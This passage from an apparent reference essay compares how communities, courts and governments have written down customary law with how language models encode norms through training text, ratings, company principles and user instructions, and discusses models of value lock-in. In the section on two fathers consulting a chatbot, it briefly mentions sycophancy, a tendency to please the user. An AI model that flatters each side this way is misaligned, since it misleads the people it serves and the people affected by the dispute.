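The leaders also had little money at stake. The usual price for a homestead and its surrounding fields was 800 Namibian dollars, which Ubink put at about US$80. Hardly any unused land remained in the Uukwambi villages, so headmen gave up only a small income when they stopped charging widows. A chief near Kumasi, Ghana's second city, would have had far more reason to dispute the wording, because a much smaller plot on the edge of that city was worth about US$1,500 in 2003.

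Uukwambi's leaders needed to regain the support they had lost by working with the colonial government, so they had good reason to include a popular norm and accept limits on their own discretion. This weakens Uukwambi as an argument for self-statements. The leaders who wrote the text did not turn it to their own advantage, but they were unusually poor and anxious to please. A secure chief with valuable land to allocate could use the same procedure to write down his own privileges and present them as the community's choice.

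It is also too early to say that the written laws won't freeze custom. Ubink concludes that the Laws of Uukwambi avoided a split between written and living custom, and for fines and widows' land this seems right. But the written rule on widows was ahead of practice in 1993, and practice caught up with it. A split will be harder to avoid when families move beyond a written rule and the leaders have to decide whether to change it. The laws provide for a review every five years, but until 2010 the reviews had changed only the fines, to keep up with the price of cattle. A fuller revision was under way when Ubink left. The draft stated explicitly that widows need not pay, and the leaders were checking the other provisions against the constitution.

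Namibia's Council of Traditional Leaders resolved that every traditional community should write down its own law. Communities that cannot agree on who leads them will find it harder to agree on a text or to revise one. In July 2026, President Netumbo Nandi-Ndaitwah expressed concern that more and more disputes over succession to traditional leadership were ending up in the civil courts, according to the Namibian Sun's *Succession court battles eroding customary law, says President* (2026).

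### Indonesia puts living law into regulations

Indonesia's new Criminal Code, Law 1 of 2023, took effect in January 2026. Article 2 allows a person to be punished under a community's "living law" for an act that the Code does not prohibit. According to the official commentary, this means customary law, most of it unwritten. But before anyone can enforce a customary offence, a regional legislature has to write it down.

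*Living Law Multiculturalism in Interfaith Determination* (Kusworo, Zulfa and colleagues, 2026) describes how a customary community can propose an offence under Government Regulation 55 of 2025. The community must go through the regional government or the regional assembly, which must then carry out research with community members, academics and civil society groups. Any resulting regional regulation must identify the community, its territory, the prohibited act, the procedure and the sanction. The offence must not duplicate anything in the Criminal Code, and it must be compatible with human rights, the constitution and Pancasila, Indonesia's state philosophy.

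When someone is accused of such an offence, a customary institution brings the accused, the victim and the community together to deliberate. An offender must carry out a customary obligation, such as a ritual or compensation, worth no more than the Code's second category of fine. A district court then confirms the outcome free of charge. An offender who does not comply faces ordinary criminal proceedings.

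Legal certainty is the reason to require a written regulation, and it is a much stronger reason for crimes than for inheritance. Relatives sharing out cattle can work out what is fair as they go, but a person facing punishment should have been able to find out beforehand that the act was forbidden. Under the 2025 regulation, a customary offence must apply to anyone who commits it in the community's territory, including migrants and visitors who did not grow up with the custom. They can learn of it from a published text. Publication also lets officials reject an abusive custom before anyone suffers under it.

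Kusworo and colleagues see the value of recognising customary law but argue that doing so by regulation destroys what made the law "living". The regulation stays fixed until the district or city government amends it, while the community goes on settling matters by its current norms, so the police and courts may face two versions of the same custom. In the terms used for African custom, Indonesia has chosen codification. Unlike the Uukwambi council, which can change its own text, an Indonesian village that has dropped a taboo must persuade politicians who represent many other people to amend the regulation.

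The money limit also distorts custom. In Bali, for instance, people treat a breach of custom as damage to the harmony between humans, God and the environment, which an offering or a ritual is supposed to repair. Kusworo and colleagues object that officials cannot sensibly convert an offering or a ritual into a category of fine. They want the government to revise this rule and let communities supervise the listing of their customs.

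Their main worry is about women and minorities. They cite the National Commission on Violence Against Women, which counted 208 local regulations from 2009 to 2018 that discriminated against women through curfews, dress codes or rules on prostitution. Another 45 regulations marginalised minority groups. The 208 is exactly the sum for the five provinces with the most such regulations, so it may not be a national total. The regulations also predate the new Code and are not necessarily based on custom. But they show that some regional politicians used their existing powers to discriminate, although the constitution was supposed to stop them. The same politicians can now enact the morals of a local majority as the custom of everyone in the area.

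In June 2026, six months after the Code took effect, Kusworo and colleagues described an early trend of regional governments adopting religious customs most readily. They attribute this to the broad public support and well-established institutions that these customs tend to have. Their study relies on legislation and scholarship and does not count regulations or punishments, so it offers only an early impression. If the trend continues, the first written versions of living law will come from communities whose religious leaders are already powerful, and women who disagree with those leaders may struggle to influence the text.

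### France revises its customs

Long before this, France faced the question of whether anyone would keep such texts up to date. In 1454 King Charles VII ordered his officials to record the customs of the kingdom. (Many historians give the date as 1453, because the French year then began at Easter.) Most of the recording took place from the 1490s onwards, mainly in the north, where regional customs governed much of private law.

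*La coutume et l'usage en France* (1997), a French legal history, describes how French provinces first recorded their customs. Local lawyers prepared a draft because they used the custom every day. An assembly of the province's three estates (clergy, nobility and commoners) then debated it before royal commissioners, and the king gave the approved text the force of law. These first recordings were binding codes, but they were also partly the community's own statement of its law, since local people, or at least their more prominent representatives, had a real say in the content.

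The law changed so quickly in the sixteenth century that many of these texts soon needed revising. In Paris, officials recorded the custom in 1510 and revised it in 1580. Written custom could therefore be renewed, but local people had less control over the revised versions. Royal commissioners wrote the drafts themselves and could add rules that nobody had yet practised. The assemblies could only accept or refuse their proposals, although some fought hard for the old rules. Kim finds in *Custom, Law, and Monarchy* that codifying customs in the king's name strengthened the crown's authority to legislate.

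Judges gained influence as well. Some later jurists wanted courts elsewhere to fill gaps in local custom with the custom of Paris, arguing that its revised articles came from carefully considered rulings of the Parlement of Paris, the city's high court. If they were right, the 1580 revision updated the text with what Woodman would have called lawyers' customary law, which did not necessarily match what Parisian families were doing.

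The custom of Paris then stayed in force until the Civil Code replaced it in 1804, and until 1866 in Quebec, a former French colony. Part of the reason, as its commentator Claude de Ferrière explained, was that the three estates that had approved a custom were difficult to assemble. In principle they should also have interpreted it, but because of this difficulty the high courts took over the job. The Uukwambi leaders have an advantage because their council is a standing body and does not need to summon a province.

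In France, people kept changing their practices while the written customs stayed the same. Jurists came to reserve the word "custom" for the written version and called unwritten practice "usage". Courts used usage to fill gaps and interpret unclear articles, but they were more reluctant to let it override the text. The royal letters approving the customs prohibited such overrides, and in 1541 a court refused to let a litigant prove a usage that contradicted a written custom. Ferrière later accepted that a new usage could replace an article that people had never followed or had stopped following. Jean Bouhier, who wrote on the custom of Burgundy, would accept a contrary usage only after a high court had confirmed it in a disputed case.

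This brought back the problem of proof that the recordings were meant to solve. Courts questioned groups of witnesses about local usage until an ordinance of 1667 abolished the procedure, and afterwards they relied on formal certificates. Legal theory also worked against a litigant who relied on a new practice. Emily Kadens explains in the Texas International Law Journal that medieval jurists commonly required at least two acts over ten years to prove a custom. But a custom that contradicted a statute had to have existed since time immemorial. Under that rule, the king made a custom harder to change by turning it into law. A South African court applied much the same test to the Mazibuko twins in 1929.

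*La coutume et l'usage en France* concludes that writing custom down made it more rigid and slowed its development, but that usage kept it from freezing completely. The evidence comes mostly from jurists, who knew more about what courts would accept than about how farmers divided their land. Still, the conclusion fits the rest of the history. Writing the customs down did not make French law uniform, since about 60 general customs and 300 local ones remained in 1789. It did help the northern customs survive alongside Roman law, which might otherwise have displaced more of them.

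The drafters of the Civil Code knew that their text would age. One of them, Jean-Étienne-Marie Portalis, observed that laws stay as they were written while people never rest. Their draft therefore described custom and usage as a supplement to the law, which would have let judges take account of practices that legislators had not foreseen. Several appeal courts objected. The judges in Rouen thought that unwritten customs could not have the force of law under a good government, least of all in a republic. The legislature left the provision out.

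## Where could community norms freeze or distort when they are built into AI?

The judges in Rouen knew they were deciding whether unwritten custom would count as law. But companies that build language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can record a community's norms without meaning to. If the wife's father in the invented bridewealth dispute asks a chatbot whether custom obliges him to return all eight cattle, he will get an answer, even though nobody at the company considered the question.

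An AI system's answer may depend on encoded norms, meaning community norms fixed in its training data, written principles or rules. Norms can enter through the text developers train a model on, ratings of its answers, and principles a company writes. Users can also state a norm in their instructions.

| Route | Who speaks for the community | What can get lost | What authority the result has | Who can correct it |
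|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | Anyone who has written about it, often outsiders | Unwritten practice, and who wrote each account | Influences every answer unless something overrides it | The developer, by further training |
| Ratings | The people or AI systems that do the rating | The reasons for a preference | Makes some kinds of answer more likely | The developer, by collecting new ratings |
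| Written principles | The company, sometimes after consulting the public | Points on which people disagreed | Guides training and sometimes the answer itself | The company |
| Instructions at the time of use | Whoever types them | The other side's account | Covers one conversation or one product | The user, or the business that runs the product |

### Who wrote the training text

Developers first train a model to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous amount of writing. They score the probability it gave to the fragment that came next, then adjust the model to raise that probability. Nobody enters a rule such as "the eldest son inherits", but the model becomes more likely to produce that sentence if many documents contain it.

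A custom that nobody wrote about leaves little trace in this process. Adebara, Toyin and colleagues (2025), in *Where Are We?*, blame the scarcity of data in many African languages largely on historical policies that favoured foreign ones. By contrast, *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, explains that publishing practices and copyright law make texts from before 1931 readily available, especially in English. Natal's code and Rattigan's digest of Punjab custom both date from that period. Official custom is therefore more likely to reach a model than whatever families settled among themselves, though this doesn't prove that any particular model learned from these two texts.

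The text used to train AI models rarely identifies its author's background. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) argue in *Large language models that replace human participants* that a passage mentioning a group may well come from an outsider, so a model that answers as a member of the group may sound like an outsider imitating one. They compared four models from 2023 with 3,200 people in the United States, some answering as members of a group and others imitating a group they didn't belong to. On questions about life in American society, the models' answers as a person with impaired vision were significantly closer to the imitations than to the members' own answers in 18 of 24 comparisons. When asked about immigration in that role, GPT-4 dwelt on being unable to see images of crowds at the border. The effect did not appear in narrower tasks, such as judging whether a message was offensive.

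Natal's board had a similar weakness because it learned about Zulu custom from magistrates and missionaries. But the board at least knew who its informants were, and Judge Chadwick could later describe what the chairman had discarded.

### How variation disappears

Wang and colleagues also found that models flatten groups, giving less varied answers than the members do. They attribute this to the way developers score predictions, which rewards likely text. That explanation seems incomplete, because if 30% of the relevant texts describe one practice, a model scores best by giving that practice a probability of about 30%. But someone who asks once sees only one answer, usually the majority's. General-purpose post-training, in which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant, also seems to amplify the flattening, according to *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026).

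Newer models still have this problem. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (2026) tested how well six leading models could predict individual people's life satisfaction from their characteristics, using a survey covering 66 countries and territories. The predictions varied much less than the real answers, although they largely preserved the links between life satisfaction and social circumstances such as income.

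*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports that models exaggerate the differences between groups. In an American survey, people's political views explained about 10% of the variation in their attitudes to gender roles, compared with 60–69% in the models' simulated answers. This is compatible with the previous finding, though the two seem to conflict. If a model makes the members of each group more alike, group membership will explain more of the remaining variation.

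An AI model could give confident, distinct accounts of Luo and Gusii marriage but miss how much Gusii families differ from one another. Natal's courts similarly came to recognise a single Zulu law. *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) describes model outputs that repeated a "single story" about a group, a one-dimensional account already common in the media. None of these studies measured how models treat variation in customary law, so the size of the effect is unknown.

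Models also lag behind social change, but less than one might expect. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) tested how four recent models thought people in 40 countries would answer questions from the World Values Survey, which has tracked attitudes for decades. When the questions named no year, the models' answers best matched surveys that were, on average, 4.5 to 7 years older than the latest one, depending on the model. In countries whose values had moved steadily in one direction, the models typically reproduced about half to two-thirds of the change. *ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 72 countries and found that, when the questions named no year, the answers matched the newest survey best in fewer than half of cases.

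A seven-year lag is short compared with that of Natal's code, which in 1975 still kept women legal minors under rules first drafted in 1878. But national attitudes are unusually well documented. Few researchers have asked villagers who keeps the house when a man dies, as Ubink did in Uukwambi, so models may be much further behind on questions like that.

### The textbook rule or what families do?

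Nobody seems to have tested whether models asked about an African or Indigenous custom give the textbook rule or current practice. Researchers have tested models on written Islamic inheritance law. In *Assessing Large Language Models on Islamic Legal Reasoning* (2025), the best models scored 93.4% and 90.6%. *MAWARITH* (2026) provides 12,500 cases for training and testing models, with solutions based on classical jurists. A high score means that a model can apply the text, which is useful to a family that follows it. But in colonial Punjab, the same answers would have misled many Muslim daughters about what a court would give them, because recorded custom put male relatives ahead of daughters.

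The nearest thing to a test of language models on African custom is *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026). Its 296 questions cover subjects such as kinship, funerals and etiquette among the Igbo of Nigeria, and native speakers checked them. On a sample of 59 questions, GPT-4o mini chose the right option 87% of the time, but only 2.3% of its explanations were fully correct. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the figures were 97.2% and 26%. Both models are now old, and a single linguist graded the explanations, so these results are weak evidence about current systems.

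When native speakers could not agree on an answer, the researchers who built the test changed or removed the question. This is sensible for a quiz, but it removes the points on which custom is in dispute. The correct option was also the same for both Igbo states they compared. A model that repeated an old textbook could therefore score as well as one that gave a careful account of how families differ.

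Language models can write about the problem. An article in LLMpedia, an encyclopedia written by language models, lists "codification versus living customary law" among contemporary debates. But we can't infer from the article how the same model would answer a widow who asks whether her brother-in-law can take her house.

A better test would use customs for which researchers have evidence of both the official rule and what people do. For example, a husband could ask whether Tsonga families have always required a first wife's consent before he marries again. The judges in *Mayelane* added that requirement themselves, but a model trained on newspaper reports of the judgment might describe it as a long-standing custom.

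Some developers are looking for better sources. *Injecting Knowledge from Social Science Journals to Improve Indonesian Cultural Understanding* (2026) describes extracting cultural facts from academic articles, so the informants are scholars. That should help where the scholars watched what people did, as Moore did on Kilimanjaro, but it will help less where they copied the rule from an earlier book.

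### Who rates the answers

A model that has only learned to predict text makes a poor assistant. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers improve it. People or other AI systems evaluate its answers against specifications, usually written by the developer, who then adjusts the model so that its answers fit those specifications better.

Rating an AI's answers has something in common with Cotran's method in Kenya, which was to ask panels how they would decide hypothetical disputes. But his panel members belonged to the peoples whose law he was recording, while someone rating an answer about bridewealth may never have seen it paid. Even a rater who knows the custom well may only be able to mark one answer as better than another, without giving a reason. If the rater preferred an answer because there was a drought, the developer won't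 learn that drought matters.

AI raters may introduce another error. When Uzor and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash grade other models' explanations, its scores for language quality closely matched the linguist's, but its scores for cultural accuracy were much too high. A developer who relied on such scores would reward explanations that are well written but culturally wrong.

### Asking the public about the principles

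OpenAI calls its written principles the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. Kolt and colleagues complain that companies often choose such principles in private and without enough public input. Both companies have tried to involve the public. In 2023 Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a constitution, and trained a model on the result.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports on a more international exercise, with about 1,000 people living in 19 countries. These included Kenya, South Africa and India, but roughly a third of the participants were in the United States and all had to read English. Each person received between five and twenty prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking, in their own language if they wished. OpenAI did not ask them to read the Model Spec.

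OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreement concerned political material, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and AI models turned these disagreements into proposed amendments, which the company reviewed internally. OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest, either on principle or because they were impractical. It also warned that public input was less likely to change more fundamental rules.

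The 80% figure is less reassuring than it sounds because, as OpenAI acknowledges, it depends on how one AI model interpreted a document that leaves much unsaid. The company also looked for preferences that participants shared, and postponed research on cultural divisions that no single default could satisfy. It did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant. OpenAI's exercise was closer to a restatement than to a self-statement in that the company drafted the rules from participants' reactions, whereas Uukwambi's leaders wrote their own text, which their council could change.

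It was also never meant to record anyone's customary law. The Kenyans took part as individuals, and nobody represented the Luo or the Gusii. The Model Spec affects custom mainly through general instructions about how to answer. One of these, which participants strongly supported, is to express uncertainty. A model that followed it could tell the wife's father that families settle these cases differently, which would help him more than a confidently stated rule.

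OpenAI can revise its principles much more easily than Tanzania has been able to revise its inheritance orders. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Spec as an evolving document with a process for changing individual parts. But a community that dislikes a change has no council or legislature that can reverse it.

### What a user can add

A user can also tell a model which norms to apply. The Laws of Uukwambi are only a few pages long, so a headwoman could paste the whole text into a chatbot and ask about a fine. The model could work from the community's own document, including its gaps, and she could replace an outdated provision by pasting in the new one.

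Naming the community does much less. Uzor and colleagues told models to answer as various people from the states of Imo or Ebonyi, including a professor and a widow. One small model's multiple-choice scores rose by 8 to 13 percentage points, which the researchers put down to more careful answering rather than knowledge of Igbo life, while several other models did worse. The choice of state changed scores by less than one percentage point. Daryani and colleagues found that naming a country made the answers far more accurate, while adding the year of the latest survey barely helped. A label can only help a model use information that was in its training text.

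Whoever writes a chatbot's instructions describes the custom on behalf of the whole community. A chief could give a chatbot his version of the community's law and offer the chatbot to villagers as a neutral adviser. Even an honest user has an interest in how the custom is described. Woodman was disturbed by lawyers who learned a custom by asking their client, and a chatbot that relies on what a user types is in much the same position.

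### Does code freeze norms more than writing does?

*Code-Driven Law* (Hildebrandt 2020) argues that putting legal norms into computer code makes them more rigid than writing them down. A programmer must write each rule as "if this, then that" and decide in advance exactly what each term covers. For example, a benefits office might use software that stops payments when a person's estimated probability of fraud passes a threshold, which someone chose before knowing anything about that person's circumstances.

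Courts interpret ordinary legislation after the legislature enacts it, and people can argue about what a word such as "reasonable" means. In code, enacting, interpreting and applying a rule become a single step. Hildebrandt concludes that code "scales the past" because it repeats earlier decisions, and "freezes the future" because it cannot adapt to unforeseen circumstances.

Hildebrandt compares written law with computer code and values its flexibility. Scholars of African custom compare it with unwritten custom, and often blame writing for making norms rigid. A magistrate applying the one-line bridewealth rule has less freedom than a family meeting, but could still ask whether a woman "leaves" a man who has already deserted her. A program that ordered repayment as soon as she registered a new address would do so whether or not he had deserted her.

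Hildebrandt was not writing about language models, and set aside systems that predict legal outcomes from data. The claim about freezing the future applies only partly to language models, since a model can respond to a sentence about dead cattle even if no programmer provided for drought. The claim about the past fits them better because, as Hildebrandt points out, nobody can train an algorithm on future data. Hildebrandt's later position paper also describes courts and governments becoming heavily dependent on systems that extrapolate from past data.

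The two kinds of system can also work together. A land office might have a language model read each claim and label the claimant "widow" or "unmarried partner", then let a program allocate the land accordingly. The model could consider a long and complicated history, but the program would act only on the label. Among the Tswana, the status of a union could stay open for years, but this system would settle it when someone filed a claim. Hildebrandt warns that the power to interpret the law then moves to the people who design the categories.

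### Norms that people keep renegotiating

In *Societal and technological progress*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) describe a very different way AI could handle norms. They work mainly at Google DeepMind but say the views are their own. They doubt that people would ever converge on one set of values, even with unlimited time and information. They compare society to a patchwork quilt of different pieces held together by conventions and institutions, and they think appropriate behaviour depends on the setting. For example, an offensive joke might be acceptable from an AI system that helps comedians but not from one that provides technical support.

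A model often receives only the words a person types. If its designers can't tell whether it will be used in a library or a casino, they have to choose behaviour that suits the stricter place. Leibo and colleagues therefore propose many specialised systems instead of one that behaves the same way everywhere. Communities would shape the norms of the systems they use, within limits set by the wider society, and the systems would keep learning from people's approval and disapproval. Users, developers, platforms and regulators would share authority.

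This is much closer to the Tswana repertoire than to Natal's code, but the essay only proposes such a system and reports no experiment in which a community used one. Deciding who customises it would be difficult. When Sidwell Nwamitwa and Philla Shilubana both claimed to be the rightful Valoyi chief, each could have supplied a different version of Valoyi law. A system that learns from approval may also learn mostly from people who are free to disapprove, and a widow who depends on her in-laws for land may not have that freedom.

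Spreading authority among several bodies could help a woman if one of them will hear her complaint against her own community. The women in Shinyanga had several such bodies to turn to, but the rules that disinherited them stayed in force.

### Two fathers and a chatbot

A language model could handle the bridewealth dispute better than the one-line rule. If the wife's father types in the whole story, the model can take account of the desertion, the children and the drought, explain that practice varies, and suggest offering two cattle. It can also draw on norms that appear to conflict, as Tswana disputants do, because no drafter has deleted one of them.

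But the husband's father can consult the same chatbot and leave out the desertion. Kolt and colleagues list sycophancy, a tendency to please the user, among AI systems' remaining faults, so each man may come away more certain that he is right. At the negotiation, they had to answer each other in front of elders who could ask about anything they had left out.

A chatbot's answer may also affect someone who never used it. If a dead man's brothers read in the answer that custom gives them his house, his widow may not find out where they got the idea. Kemunto could tell the court that her husband had driven her away, but the widow has no hearing at which to say that families in her village no longer give the house to the brothers. She can correct the chatbot in her own conversation, but her brothers-in-law may still get the old answer in theirs.

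A chatbot's answer usually binds nobody, but neither did Kenya's restatement before courts began treating it much like a code. Hildebrandt describes a similar danger with software that estimates an offender's risk of reoffending. The judge remains responsible for the decision, but may be swayed by the "aura of objectivity" that people attribute to computers. A magistrate settling an ordinary estate may already have a textbook and a chief's letter that agree. A chatbot's answer would look like a third source, even if both it and the letter were based on the textbook.

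## Can AI systems keep up with norms that change?

Unlike a textbook, an AI system can change when families stop following the norms it describes. Developers regularly replace their models, and some assistants keep a record of what users told them in earlier conversations. An assistant that kept learning could follow a changing norm more closely than any code or restatement. But it would also influence the people it was learning from, and might reinforce views they would otherwise have abandoned. Researchers call this danger value lock-in, meaning that values or norms become hard to change.

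### How far behind would people fall?

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models a population in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. V stands for the user's values, M for the assistant's representation of them, and E for the values that would serve the user best in current conditions. If a Chagga father had owned such an assistant when land on Kilimanjaro was running out, V would have been his view of how to divide his land, M the version of that view in the assistant's memory, and E the division that made sense once his sons could no longer clear new plots.

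At each step, the father learns from experience, which closes a fraction w of the distance between V and E. The assistant gives advice that suits the values in its memory, and this closes a fraction α of the distance between V and M. The assistant also updates its memory, closing a fraction λ of the distance between M and V. The simulations add chance and the influence of neighbours, but without them the equations are:

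change in V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

change in M = λ(V − M)

If conditions move at a steady speed v, the father ends up following them at a fixed distance:

lag = (α + λ)v / (λw)

The formula follows from the steady state, in which E, the father and the assistant all move by v at each step. The assistant keeps pace with the father only when it is v/λ behind him. At that distance, it pulls him back by αv/λ at every step. His own learning has to offset this pull and still move him forward by v, so a fraction w of his distance behind E must equal v + αv/λ.

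The table uses the simulations' default drift (v = 0.002) and human learning rate (w = 0.05), on a scale where values run from −1 to 1.

| Case | α | λ | Lag | Steps behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI influence | 0 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 20 |
| AI influence, slow updates | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 40 |
| AI influence, fast updates | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.048 | 24 |

In the model, the assistant doubles the lag, and faster updates remove most of the increase. Doubling the lag does little harm at these settings, lowering a user's payoff from about 0.997 to 0.987, where 1 means a perfect fit with conditions. Nobody has measured α, λ or w for real users, and a step has no fixed length in days or years, so the formula is better evidence of what increases the lag than of how large the lag would be.

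Tomašev and colleagues prove that any increase in α makes the long-run error larger. This follows largely from their assumption that the assistant draws only on the user's past. A real assistant could tell the father that his neighbours had started dividing their land differently. In an extension of the model, the user learns about the world partly through the assistant's outdated picture of it. If half of his learning comes this way, the lag in the second row rises from 0.08 to 0.18.

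The father might not notice the problem, because he decides whether to trust the assistant by comparing its picture with his own values, and the two are only 0.02 apart in the second row. At the default settings, he would keep using it more than 99% of the time. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap and show that sycophancy makes it harder to escape.

### A norm that is never updated

A developer's written rule may not learn from users at all. Setting λ to zero in the equations represents this case and keeps M where it started. The gap between the user and current conditions then grows without limit, eventually by αv/(α + w) at each step. This calculation is this reference's own, not the paper's.

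With α = 0.1 and the same drift and human learning rate, the gap grows by about 0.0013 per step. After 1,000 steps, conditions have moved 2 units but the user has moved only about 0.66, though the user keeps adapting, and the payoff has fallen from 1 to about 0.03. The gap keeps growing because the assistant never learns. If it learned slowly, the gap would settle at a fixed size.

The calculation assumes that people keep listening to advice however outdated it becomes. Gutmann's 1926 account of Chagga law never changed, but families did not consult it before dividing their land, so its α was close to zero. Natal's code, by contrast, had courts to enforce it. An outdated norm in an AI system will probably do little harm if people use the system out of curiosity, and much more if a land office relies on it.

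Tomašev and colleagues also consider an assistant that learns from its user while being pulled toward a fixed text written by the developer. In their example, the circumstances of two communities call for opposite values, +1 and −1, and the text is at zero. If the text pulls on the assistant as strongly as the user does, and the other settings stay at their defaults, the communities settle at about +0.5 and −0.5, even if they have no contact with each other. If conditions also drift while the text stays fixed, the gap in the equations again grows without limit, so learning from users does not fully make up for a text that nobody revises.

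### Sudden changes

Norms sometimes change quickly, as they did for the Valoyi after South Africa adopted a constitution that made women equal to men. To study such changes, Tomašev and colleagues simulated 1,000 users with assistants and suddenly moved the best values by 0.8 units. They counted the steps until the average payoff returned to 90% of its earlier level. The more influence the assistants had, the longer recovery took, and the delay increased sharply when α was above 0.25 and λ was below 0.1.

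In a run with a larger shock of 1.5 units, users with α = 0.1 recovered quickly. Those with α = 0.5 were still badly out of step, and still using their assistants heavily, when the run ended 120 steps later. The paper's description of them as trapped is probably too strong. With the default values of λ and w, the equations imply that the remaining gap halves about every 89 steps at α = 0.5 and every 32 steps at α = 0.1, so the simulation may have been too short to show the recovery.

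So far, the environment, E, has changed independently of what people think. Custom is different, since a norm is useful partly because other people follow it. In another version of the model, the environment responds to the average user, so slower users also slow the environment. Tomašev and colleagues call this double stagnation. It would be hard to detect, since people can look well adapted to norms that have slowed down along with them. A researcher looking for mismatches between an AI system's advice and local practice might find few and conclude that the system was accurate.

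### What the model leaves out

All these results come from equations and simulations, not observations of people. Every simulated user has an assistant, and all users respond to it in the same way. Nobody is born or dies, although customs may change partly because younger people take over from older ones. Except in the version with a developer's text, each assistant follows one person. A widow's assistant and her brother-in-law's assistant would each learn their own user's view of who should keep the house, but not necessarily what families in the village do.

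The model also assumes that fitting current conditions is good. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that conditions can change for the worse, for instance when protections for human rights erode, and that holding people to earlier values might then protect them. If a chief gains the power to evict anyone who contradicts him, the values that best fit the new conditions are those that favor obedience, and his villagers would be better off with an assistant that was slow to adopt them.

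### When people and AI learn from each other

A general-purpose chatbot learns from many people at once. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a mathematical model to examine what happens if those people then treat its answers as independent information. In the model, a group of people and one AI estimate the same unknown quantity. Each person makes observations and also hears the AI's estimate. But the AI bases its estimate on what people already believe, so anyone who accepts it partly counts their own belief twice and becomes more confident in it. The AI then learns this more confident belief and passes it on.

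Too much trust between people and an AI can keep a group from settling on the truth. This will almost certainly happen, however many observations the group's members make, if the product of three numbers is above 1: the number of people, the weight the AI gives each person's belief, and the weight each person gives the AI's. With 100 people, both weights need only be slightly above 0.1. There may be no true answer to how many cattle a father ought to return, but the number that fathers in the district now return is a matter of fact. A whole village could get that number wrong while everyone thought they had checked.

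Qiu and colleagues also ran simulations in which 100 agents debated four contentious topics and consulted an authority that only summarized their views. The small model GPT-4.1 Nano played both the agents and the authority. On every topic, opinions clustered near one end of the scale. This is weak evidence about people, because the researchers told the agents how much to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence.

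Their evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations with OpenAI's models over a year. They measured the variety of users' messages that touched on morality, politics or religion. Variety fell over the year among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5 Turbo. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three model version changes that they could test. But when they followed the most active 1% of users individually, only two of six measures fell by a statistically significant amount. They say they are not yet certain why variety dropped.

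WildChat is also an unusual sample. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compared it with the conversations of about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot and found that it heavily overrepresented expert users and contained a lot of automated traffic. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) found that WildChat users quickly settled into habitual phrasing, but that 246 people who switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 began to vary it again. This suggests that a new model can unsettle habits as well as reinforce them, although phrasing is not the same as values. Nobody appears to have directly replicated the test by Qiu and colleagues.

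Later experiments have examined parts of the loop. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that short discussions made people's moral judgments more lenient or severe, depending on the chatbot's position, and that the effect lasted at least two weeks. This suggests that α can be well above zero. But these chatbots moved people towards new judgments, while the assistants in Tomašev and colleagues' model pull people back to their old ones.

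In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked with a chatbot about relationships every day for five days. Some of the chatbots had information about the user and others did not. How close participants felt to the AI, and how useful they found it, depended more on repeated use than on whether it had this information. The experiment did not measure moral values, but it gives some reason to doubt the model's assumption that an assistant gains influence mainly by matching its user.

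### Keeping encoded norms up to date

Tomašev and colleagues suggest reducing the assistant's influence when a user is far behind current conditions, while also speeding up its learning. In their simulation, reducing the influence alone was not enough, because the assistant kept its old picture of the user and later pulled the user back toward it. In practice, developers would need some substitute measure of which values suit the user's circumstances now. For custom, that means finding out what people do, which the judges in *Bhe* were unable to do. An assistant that learns so fast that it adopts whatever its user said last can also hardly correct that user.

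Scheduled revision is a simpler way to repair ossification, as it would be for a code or restatement, but someone has to collect new evidence for every review. If an AI company revises its principles every few months without learning anything new about a village, it will only reissue the same norm.

The revised text also has to reach the model. When OpenAI changed its Model Spec in October 2026, its existing models did not yet fully follow the new version, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026). Kolt and colleagues propose collections of local legal rules that developers would update regularly and AI systems would consult when answering. A community that changed its rule on widows could then correct the entry without waiting for a new model. These collections would need constant upkeep, and whoever controls an entry can make it serve their own interests.

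Another option is to store decisions instead of rules. Kolt and colleagues describe research on guiding AI systems with a repository of past cases. In the invented bridewealth dispute, the entry would record the elders' settlement along with the desertion, the children and the drought. Recording these facts reduces the distortion caused by stating custom in the abstract.

Old cases can also harden into fixed rules, as they did in Ghana and Nigeria, unless people can challenge them cheaply. A repository could give the date and place of every case and let a father submit a dozen recent settlements without hiring a lawyer. But the families in those settlements would lose some privacy, and people with cattle at stake might invent settlements. Somebody would have to check the entries, and that person's decisions could become a new kind of lawyers' customary law.

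Asking the people concerned can repair distortion, and also capture if researchers speak to widows and younger people away from the chief. It takes the most work of these remedies. The companies' public-input exercises dealt with general principles, whereas Ubink spent about six months in Uukwambi to learn how one community used a short text. People who have asked a chatbot about their custom may also repeat its answer to the researcher, through the feedback loop that Qiu and colleagues describe. Asking who kept the house after the last death in the family would be safer than asking who is supposed to inherit.

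### Rules or judgment?

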